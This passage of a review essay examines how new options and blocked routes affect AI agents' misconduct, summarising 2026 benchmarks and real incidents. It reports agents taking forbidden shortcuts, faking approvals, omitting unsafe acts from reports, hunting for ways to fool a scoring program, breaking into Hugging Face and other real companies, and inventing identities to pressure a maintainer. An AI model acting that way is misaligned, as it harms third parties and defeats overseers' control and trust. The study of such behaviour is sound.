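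More freedom to act doesn't always lead to more violations. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) predicted that agents calling banking tools one step at a time would often skip required checks, such as confirming a customer's identity before disclosing information. It compared several harnesses, including one that runs the checks itself. Three harnesses produced no such violations in 144 matched episodes, and another produced five.

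### Stronger tools than the job needs

If agents tend to seek power, they might choose a stronger tool over a weaker one that would do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models and 544 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had six tools that could each complete the task, but three of them had wider access or fewer safeguards than the others. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only reads calendars or one that can also open emails and files.

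The agent had permission to use all six tools, so choosing a stronger one was unnecessary rather than forbidden. Write *p*(*t*) for the privilege level of a tool *t*. Using a tool *h* is *over-privileged* if there is another tool *l*, also sufficient for the task, that the agent hasn't yet ruled out and for which

*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*).

The main measure is the share of scenarios in which an agent makes such a choice within five turns. Yang and colleagues also counted how many weaker tools the agent tried first. To see how agents respond to setbacks, they made the weaker tools return temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a failed connection.

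Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Agents most often chose administrator-level access or tools that skip safety checks, and least often chose tools that affect more users or systems than the task involves.

GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It did so after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that picked its first tool at random would start with a stronger one half the time, so this model clearly preferred weaker tools. Failed attempts weakened that preference, which looks more like a growing belief that the weaker tools don't work than an attraction to power. That belief may be sensible after two failed connections, but the researchers still count switching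 to a stronger tool at that point as over-privileged because an untried weaker tool remains.

Training agents to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make them choose weaker tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at choosing weaker tools worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%.

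All the tools were simulated, and each scenario had several that could substitute for one another. Real tools usually overlap less neatly, and they can differ in convenience as well as power. *The Troy Moment* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison, which gave agents impossible tasks and either a narrow or a wide set of tools. The wide set allowed more kinds of action but also made editing easier. The comparison can't separate these two changes, so the researchers call the wide set's effect an association.

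### Forbidden shortcuts and blocked routes

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the agent could use a stronger tool without breaking a rule. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested shortcuts that were usually forbidden. They built seven computer tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its team runs short of budget. The official route is to scale back services and request an extension, while the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

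They made eight versions of each task and ran each version three times with ten models, for 1,680 trials. Agents took the shortcut in 86 trials (5.1%). The counts below are calculated from this total and the reported differences between versions.

| Version of the task | Trials with shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the agent is watched | 6 | 2.9% |
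| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

When the official route worked and the rule was clear, agents broke the rule in about 2% of trials. They had little reason to take the shortcut, since they used it only 8.1% of the time even with permission. Blocking the official route had a much larger effect than permission, raising shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points.

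An agent with fixed preferences can follow a rule while the official route works and break it when that route fails. It will do this if it ranks finishing the job officially first, taking the shortcut second and leaving the job unfinished last. Another agent, which would rather leave the job unfinished than break the rule, behaves identically until the official route fails. Misconduct can therefore increase when an agent loses a permitted option, even if it gains no forbidden one.

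In the blocked version of the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 covered a 500-credit shortfall by taking credits from another team, and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Agents usually left tasks unfinished when the official route was blocked, completing only 12% of them.

The researchers then reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut to help with its task. In 74 of those it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy, or a document stating the limit, before crossing it. Ignorance of the rule therefore probably doesn't explain most cases, although opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it.

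The rate varied widely by model and task. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases. In a small follow-up on those three tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the official route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the obstacle.

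*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) also sets office tasks in which an agent cannot fully meet the user's goal without breaking a rule. In one case, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that nobody had given, then submitted a regulatory return without the chief financial officer's signature.

### Adding pressure to a failing tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when the permitted way to complete a task fails and they are under pressure to finish. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. The agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated. It is told that either tool would complete the task, but that it must not use the harmful one, and what damage that tool would do.

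Each time the agent calls the safe tool correctly, the tool returns an error and a note that the fault lies elsewhere. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages. Depending on the version, these might stress deadlines, money or scarce resources, or offer the agent more power. The trial ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

Among the four models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of harmful choices, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. All four chose the harmful tool much more often under high pressure than without pressure. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure weakens the effect of safety training.

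However, as pressure builds in this design, the safe tool also keeps failing and the agent gets more chances to use the harmful one. If an agent had a constant 5% chance of using the harmful tool after each message, however insistent the message was, the chance that it had done so at least once after twelve messages would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Harmful choices could therefore accumulate even if later messages had no more influence than earlier ones. To isolate the effect of pressure, a study would need a comparison in which the safe tool fails just as often but the messages stay neutral.

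The researchers also renamed the harmful tools while keeping their descriptions and the warnings about them. OpenAI's o4-mini used these tools in 15.8% of cases when the names sounded harmful and in 59.3% when they sounded innocent, although the forbidden act, its usefulness and the rule were the same. The model seems to have relied heavily on the name to recognise what it shouldn't do.

### Ordinary errors without an attacker

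Agents often meet accidental obstacles, such as missing files and broken links. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven such errors, without any attacker or message urging the agent on. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (65%), the agent did at least one thing that the researchers rated as a medium or severe risk, such as searching unrelated files, bypassing an access control or emailing a stranger.

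In one run, an agent sent a website so many requests for a dataset that the site temporarily refused them. The agent looked for other ways to get the data and found the site owner's CV, which contained an email address. It then wrote to the owner to ask for the data, although the user hadn't asked it to contact anyone.

An early trial had consequences outside the simulation. An agent looking for a missing text file on a researcher's website read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories, including one that contained a safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

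The researchers also ran the same tasks without errors for comparison. In 406 successful runs, they found 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 in runs with errors. Errors also made runs two to three times longer, which gives an agent more chances to do harm. But the rate per step was about 160 times higher, so length alone can't explain the difference. The agents had the same tools in both conditions, but the errors removed the simple way of finishing the task.

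Jha and colleagues recorded whether an agent planned, attempted or completed each unsafe act, which gives a clearer picture of attempts than the bank-transfer study does. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5 attempted 74.0% of the unsafe acts it planned and completed 85.2% of those it attempted. It therefore completed about 63% of the acts it planned, so counting only completed acts would miss more than a third of its plans. Across all models, agents' final reports left out 41% of the completed acts that the researchers rated as medium or severe.

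The 65% isn't directly comparable with the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices*. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues defined one shortcut for each task and checked automatically whether the agent took it. Jha and colleagues drew up a list of 13 risky behaviours from agents' transcripts and had a language model identify them. Human experts agreed closely with its labels, but when a second model reviewed 150 transcripts with risky behaviour, the two models agreed on whether a transcript contained any in only 82% of cases. Some of the 13 behaviours are also less serious than a clear policy breach.

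### Weaknesses that agents mostly left alone

In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) ran about 10,000 trials with seven models and found that most avoided a forbidden shortcut under nearly every prompt he tried. The agents had to write simple code that passed five tests, but he had hidden a weakness in the testing program that let them get full marks without writing working code. Every prompt told the agent to respect all rules and access policies, and the prompts differed in only one other sentence.

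The 37 versions of that sentence covered twelve possible influences. Nine of these, including threats, rewards, urgency, praise of the agent's ability and assurances that nothing it did would last, produced no detectable exploitation. One influence, changing what the agent took its task to be, had a strong effect. Sentences of this kind raised the exploitation rate on Claude Sonnet 4 from 0–2% to as much as 40%, even though the agent was still instructed to respect the rules. They also raised it on some other models, but GPT-4.1 never exploited the weakness in 1,850 trials.

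This is good evidence that an available shortcut isn't enough to make these agents cheat. But the tasks were short exercises, such as sorting a list, that the agents could pass by doing the work, so they had little to gain by cheating. We can't tell from these results what the same agents would do with a task they couldn't solve.

Ease of access also mattered. When Mouzouni planted a different weakness that took a single command to find, Claude Sonnet 4 used it in 12 of 100 trials with an ordinary prompt. An agent that doesn't use a hidden weakness may not have found it. Mouzouni argues that agents told to list every file saw the weakness and left it alone, but he didn't keep full transcripts of the main trials, so it is hard to know what the agents noticed.

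The study could also have missed small effects. With 50 trials for each prompt and model, it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true exploitation rate of 5%. It also identified cheating by searching for certain words in the agent's actions, so it could have missed subtler methods.

### Whether newer models behave differently

Mouzouni compared four OpenAI models on the prompts that had produced the most exploitation. The average exploitation rate fell from 9.2% for o4-mini, released in April 2025, to 6.8% for GPT-5-mini, released that August. It was 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for GPT-5.4-nano, both released in March 2026. Better safety training may explain the decline, but GPT-5.4-nano is a very small model and may not have been able to find and use the weakness.

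Jha and colleagues found the opposite trend for five of their 13 risky behaviours, which became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These behaviours, such as getting round restrictions on a website, need some technical skill.

Both trends could be real, because Mouzouni's agents could do their task honestly while Jha's had run into an obstacle. Newer models may be better at ignoring shortcuts they don't need and more resourceful when stuck. But resourcefulness doesn't have to lead to violations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the forbidden shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, even when the official route was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another advanced model, took a shortcut in 16.7% of its trials. Li and colleagues also found no consistent link between how many tasks a model could complete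 and how often it acted unsafely.

So a model's release date is a poor predictor of how it will behave. Developers have released newer flagship models since most of these tests, and the rates may not apply to them.

### Availability, need, pressure and framing

The table groups the main comparisons by what the researchers changed.

| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Agents without and with operating instructions and rules (Li and colleagues) | Unsafe actions rose from 0–4% to 7–23% |
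| Need | Official route open or blocked (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | Shortcuts rose from 1.9% to 17.6% |
| Need | Tasks without and with errors (Jha and colleagues) | Harmful steps rose from 0.41 to 66.8 per 1,000 |
| Pressure | Ordinary or critical stakes, official route open (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | No change, at 1.9% |
| Pressure | No pressure or high pressure, safe tool failing (Sehwag and colleagues) | Harmful choices rose sharply |
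| Framing | Harmful or innocent tool names, o4-mini (Sehwag and colleagues) | Harmful choices rose from 15.8% to 59.3% |
| Framing | Ordinary or redefined task, Claude Sonnet 4 (Mouzouni) | Exploitation rose from 0–2% to as much as 40% |

The results on pressure seem to conflict, but the clerk's sum may reconcile them. Let *G* be the value an agent places on finishing its job, *e* the extra effort the official route takes, and *m* how much the agent minds breaking the rule. If we leave out any penalty, the official route is worth *G* − *e*, the shortcut is worth *G* − *m*, and stopping is worth zero.

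When the official route is open and worth taking, the agent prefers the shortcut only if *m* is smaller than *e*. It gets *G*, the value of finishing, either way, so raising *G* doesn't change its choice. If the official route is blocked, the agent has to choose between the shortcut and stopping, and it takes the shortcut if *G* is larger than *m*. Raising *G* can then change what it does. For example, an agent with *m* = 130 stops when *G* is 100 but breaks the rule when *G* is 200.

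This matches the results so far. Critical stakes had no effect in *Instrumental Choices* when the official route was open, and neither did threats or rewards in Mouzouni's solvable coding tasks. In PropensityBench, where the safe tool always failed, agents made harmful choices more often under pressure. The evidence from banking is less clear. *The Harness Is the Model* reports that violations rose only from 8.8% to 9.7% when agents faced an impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets, a difference that could be chance. It cites larger effects in a study of procurement agents facing financial incentives and pressure from managers.

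Framing can lead an agent to break a rule even when the official route is open, because it can lower *m*. An agent that doesn't recognise an act as a violation has no reason to mind it. Pressure might also lower *m* if an insistent manager makes a rule seem less important, and then the stakes wouldn't fully cancel out.

A direct test would vary both the stakes and whether the official route works, using the same tasks and models. If the sum is right, higher stakes should lead to more violations only when the official route is blocked. *Instrumental Choices* comes close, but it raised the stakes only in versions where the official route still worked.

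## Cases from 2026 in which agents went beyond their permitted access

In most of these tests, the agents could harm only an invented bank or office. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents they were testing had acted against real people and companies. Nearly all of these agents were taking tests of hacking skill, so they had permission to break into some systems. They exceeded that permission by targeting systems unrelated to the test.

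### A software service that became a message board

The largest case began on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on several files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access and couldn't open them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory, an internal service from which agents install software. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

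Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that agents elsewhere might have it, and left a note on Artifactory asking them to upload it. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own, using the service as a message board.

OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could install software. That login was all they needed to leave notes on the message board, but no agent could do so until one of them had discovered that it was possible.

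By 26 May, agents had also used a weakness in Artifactory to get online. In late June, they gained administrator control of it. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

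### The attack on Hugging Face

The restarted tests included ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent could run commands and install software in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and other agents. The instructions allowed the agent to use only one specified weakness in the target and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

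METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what happened next. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Many agents therefore couldn't succeed by the official route, as in some versions of *Instrumental Choices*. Late on 8 July, one agent with an impossible task started a new message board. About 1,200 agents joined it, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

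Some of the agents searched the internet for logins to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found working logins and posted them to the board. Agents got into the company's systems the next day, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later (OpenAI, 2026).

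One episode in METR's timeline is close to a test of how opportunity affects misconduct. Early on 11 July, an agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent posted a way to repeat this. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Their weights and assigned tasks had not changed, but they could now do something they could not do before.

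However, the post added an option and also showed each agent that its peers thought Hugging Face was worth attacking, and hundreds of others were soon attacking it. The leader experiments had a similar problem, because their instruction sheets also contained hints about what to do with the new option.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their permissions. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using an illegitimate login but decided not to shut down or delete any of Hugging Face's machines.

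Another agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and put the idea to the board. It dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. The second agent had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face logins. The clerk's sum can describe this only if *m*, how much an agent minds an act, varies widely from one forbidden act to another. We can't use an agent's refusal to deceive a stranger to predict whether it will break into a company.

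METR had about 1,300 transcripts recording what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. A search of them found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them did.

### What the agents were looking for

Press accounts and METR differ on why the agents went beyond their permitted access. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, Fortune described agents that were looking for more information for their impossible tasks and thought it might be on an outside website. METR concludes that most of them were trying to find out how the test was scored.

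The difference arises because the agents could already generate the correct flag for any task, having worked out how within hours of starting the board. But they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face held material that would show them how to fool this program.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had generated. The agents greatly overestimated *p*, the chance of being caught, but this didn't make them behave better. They were still trying to get the marks, so they set out to defeat the check they expected and broke into a real company in the process.

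METR used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The model labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scoring program and about 30% as mainly interested in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. But it found several motives in most agents, with 97 showing some interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or transcripts, so the press accounts are incomplete but not baseless. METR says the two motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check the labels carefully.

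Under either explanation, the agents wanted a passing score. If they were looking for solutions, they were cheating on a test. If they were trying to fool the scoring program, that is closer to reward tampering, as when the invoice agent edits the ledger used to measure its work.

The labels also give some evidence on whether agents seek options because they are generally useful. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or logins, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. METR notes that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. This looks more like the behaviour described by the power-seeking theorems than anything in the office tests does, although these agents were pursuing one known goal and the theorems concern goals drawn at random.

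Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the others on the board. The clerk's sum leaves this out, since it includes only the value an agent places on finishing its own job. One researcher METR spoke to said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they volunteered.

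OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI also reports that the research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access, so the July agents may already have had some practice.

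METR's investigation examined only 7 to 13 July in depth, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and METR can't rule out that its account of what they did was misleading.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

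OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

Claude's task in each run was to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other and left the machines connected to the internet. Claude could therefore attack real companies, although its instructions implied that it couldn't.

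Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching a fictional company and attacked a real one with a matching web address. It did this in four runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
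- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself out of the idea that the internet was real, partly because it took the date on the machines, which was in 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

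Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That assessment seems fair for much of what happened. An agent that believes a company is imaginary isn't choosing to harm a real one, so its attack is weak evidence of what it would do if it knew the company was real. Anthropic still thinks the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, regardless of what it believed.

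Opus 4.7's conduct is harder to excuse because, once it had recognised that the system was real, it was in much the same position as the OpenAI agents that knew they were out of scope. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which may have been an honest mistake or a rationalisation.

Only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and the company was investigating its own products. It was discussing an outside review with METR when it published its findings.

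### AISI's 122 runs

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, while Anthropic's agents had it by mistake. AISI wanted to measure what capable models could do, so it let them download tools freely and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. The agents had to solve hacking challenges on two simulated networks. AISI didn't tell them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

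AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people and organisations. They came from 10 of 122 runs. Most were part of one sustained effort by an agent running Mythos 5 to insert harmful code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a project maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

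The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Still, these were attempted violations, and they failed because a person was paying attention. AISI says several of them nearly succeeded.

AISI concludes that the agents did this to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This again resembles a blocked official route. But in other runs, agents did the same even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake doesn't explain every case. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

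AISI reports how many runs it made, so we can calculate rates. We can use its totals to work out how many Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, because both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
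| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence, because they had about nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaved in 20% of its runs would still have no incidents in nine runs about 13% of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). The rate for Mythos 5 is also uncertain. If its runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%.

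The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these, so one run gave others options they wouldn't otherwise have had. The 19 actions weren't fully independent either, since many were steps in a single plan, so the number of runs is a better measure.

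### Exceeding a permission and using a forgotten one

AI assistants can also exceed their permissions in everyday use, outside hacking tests. In Australia, one did so after its user asked it to book a gym class that was already full. Here too, the official route was blocked, but much less was at stake.

A Meta agent accepted a sale under an "always allow" setting that its owner had forgotten about. The owner may have been just as surprised as the gym-goer, but the problem was different because this agent, unlike the Australian assistant, stayed within its permission.

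Suppose a company lets its invoice agent pay any bill below £500 without asking. The manager who set the limit was thinking of stationery, but the agent pays £400 for a subscription that the manager would have refused. Someone who checks the agent's payments against its permissions will find nothing wrong, because the permission was broader than the manager's wishes. The same check would catch a £900 bill paid without asking.

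So an owner's surprise isn't enough to show that an agent broke a rule, though an agent that broke no rule may still have behaved badly. An agent that acts on the exact wording of its permission will use any permission its owner forgot to withdraw, whereas a human bookkeeper with the same standing permission might have asked about the subscription because it was so unlike the earlier bills.

The hacking tests show that permissions can be unclear in other ways. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, but Anthropic had no right to give it access to other companies' systems. AISI's instructions didn't forbid fake identities, but GitHub, where the agent used them, confirmed that the agent's activity had broken its terms of service. Only the ExploitGym instructions plainly ruled out what the agents did, because they allowed the agents to exploit a single specified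 weakness.

### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

We can't work out how often agents misbehave from a list of incidents, because it leaves out the runs without one. Ten violations would be far more alarming in 20 runs than in a million. We have no total number of runs for the Australian and Meta cases, and the totals for the other cases are partial and easy to misread.

Anthropic found six such runs, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 for AISI. But Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access. We don't know in how many of those runs Claude came across a real system that it might have mistaken for its target. If it did so in only 600, for example, the rate among those runs would be 1%. AISI's total is more useful because all 122 runs had open internet access by design.

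The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents we count. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so the 700 attackers were roughly 1% to 4% of the total. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. The second figure is more relevant to opportunity, because most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board and so never had the option. But we shouldn't expect the same rate from ordinary agents, because those on the board had usually got there by looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task.

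METR also analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour in a report covering February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automatically generated summary, about 25 involved deception, and five involved actions that could fool a user even on closer review. The incidents show what kinds of misconduct occur, but not what share of all misconduct is deceptive, because successful deception is less likely to be recorded, and an obvious lie may be more likely to be recorded than a dull mistake.

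According to the one rate given in the same summary, agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Cheating can make a run successful, so the share among all runs could be lower. For example, if 100 agents attempt a task, 21 succeed honestly, 4 succeed by cheating, and none cheat and fail, then 16% of successful runs involve cheating but only 4% of all runs do.

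Incidents can also go uncounted, because the known cases depend partly on who looked and who chose to publish. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and the company hadn't yet been able to reach the third. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions another OpenAI case that Irregular found.

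### Agents that testers had asked to hack

Even an accurate rate from these tests might not apply to an AI assistant in an office, because most of the agents had instructions to break into something and their developers' filters were off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the steps in the Hugging Face attack. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

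As with the blocked bank transfers, these points are better evidence about harm than about dispositions. Dispositions will matter again if a filter fails or doesn't cover a new kind of act.

An instruction to hack is a better excuse because it can change how an agent interprets its job, as some of the prompts did in Mouzouni's coding tests. An agent that has spent hours attacking one computer may find it natural to attack the next.

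But nobody had asked the agents to break into anything when the OpenAI case began in May. They needed a few files for a spreadsheet and a protein database. One agent tried to get round its internet restrictions, and another used a Hugging Face login that somebody had left exposed online. These were training tasks rather than customers' requests, and OpenAI doesn't say how many other agents stopped when they couldn't find a file. In these two cases, though, a missing file was enough for an agent to look for another way to get it.

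According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask after an incident, among other things, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced its behaviour. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. To answer the first, researchers could rerun the same model many times in a contained copy of the situation, adding or removing one option at a time. METR could not do this with the research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

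## Whether opportunity reveals, tempts or changes an agent

When an agent misuses a new option, at least three explanations are possible. The option may have revealed a disposition the agent already had, which is the assumption behind the clerk's sum. It may have tempted the agent into an act that the agent judged wrong. Or using the option may have changed the agent, so that it behaves worse from then on, even in familiar situations.

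Suppose the clerk steals during a week when she has the key, and the owner then takes it back. If the key only revealed what she was like, or if it tempted her, she goes back to behaving as she did before. But if it tempted her, she would have had a reason to refuse it. If having the key changed her, she might now start stealing from the till, which she could have done before she had the key.

| What the key did | Would she have given something up to avoid getting it? | How does she behave once it is gone? |
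|---|---|---|
| Revealed her disposition | No | As before |
| Tempted her | Yes, if she saw the temptation coming | As before |
| Changed her | Possibly | Differently |

These signs can mislead. An honest clerk may refuse a key so that nobody can suspect her, and a thief may behave better after losing the key because she thinks the owner has noticed something. Still, the signs are more informative than a clerk's conduct during the week with the key, which is the only kind of evidence researchers collect in most experiments. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second study, for example, kept every option they gained, so we don't know how they would have behaved if they had gone back to one follower and three options.

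### Power as a test of character

According to a saying often attributed to Abraham Lincoln, the way to test a man's character is to give him power. Some psychologists defend a similar theory. Most people adjust their behavior to what others expect of them and might do to them. Powerful people depend less on others, so they can ignore more of this pressure and act more according to their own traits.

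*Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) tested this theory in five experiments. In one, 52 students filled in the missing letters of 15 words. For half the students, five of the words related to power, such as "boss" and "authority". All the students then invented names for pastas, nuclear elements and painkillers, after seeing examples they were told not to copy. On average, students who had completed the power words avoided the examples' endings in 40% of their names, compared with 18% in the other group. In a later experiment, on negotiation, power made people rely more on their own attitude to sharing and less on their opponent's reputation.

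Galinsky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which power made people more generous if they cared about others, and more self-serving if they kept track of favours. The two types behaved alike when they lacked power. If that is right, Acton's dictum describes only some people, and power should improve the conduct of others.

However, the word experiment didn't test opportunity in the strict sense, because completing the word "boss" gave students no new options. They could already invent any name they liked. Completing the word seems instead to have changed how much weight they gave to the examples. So even if power brings out existing traits, it may do so by briefly changing how people choose. Completing a few words is also very different from holding real power, such as running a company.

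Guinote, Weick and Cai argue in *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* that the theory is only partly right. They think powerful people act on whatever comes to mind most easily, which is usually their own habits and preferences but can be something the situation suggests. In one experiment, 30 people listed all the charities they could think of. Two weeks later, expecting to play either a manager or a subordinate, they chose three charities to receive a donation. Among those given a blank screen, managers picked charities from nearer the top of their own earlier lists than subordinates did (an average rank of 2.8 against 5.5). Among those given a list of 13 well-known charities, managers did not (6.7 against 5.6). These averages are rough because each group had only seven or eight people.

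This matters for the study of misconduct because new options often come with a suggestion about how to use them. A leader reading her instruction sheet is more like someone choosing from the list of charities than someone facing a blank screen. Power should reveal most about people who have to think of the misuse themselves.

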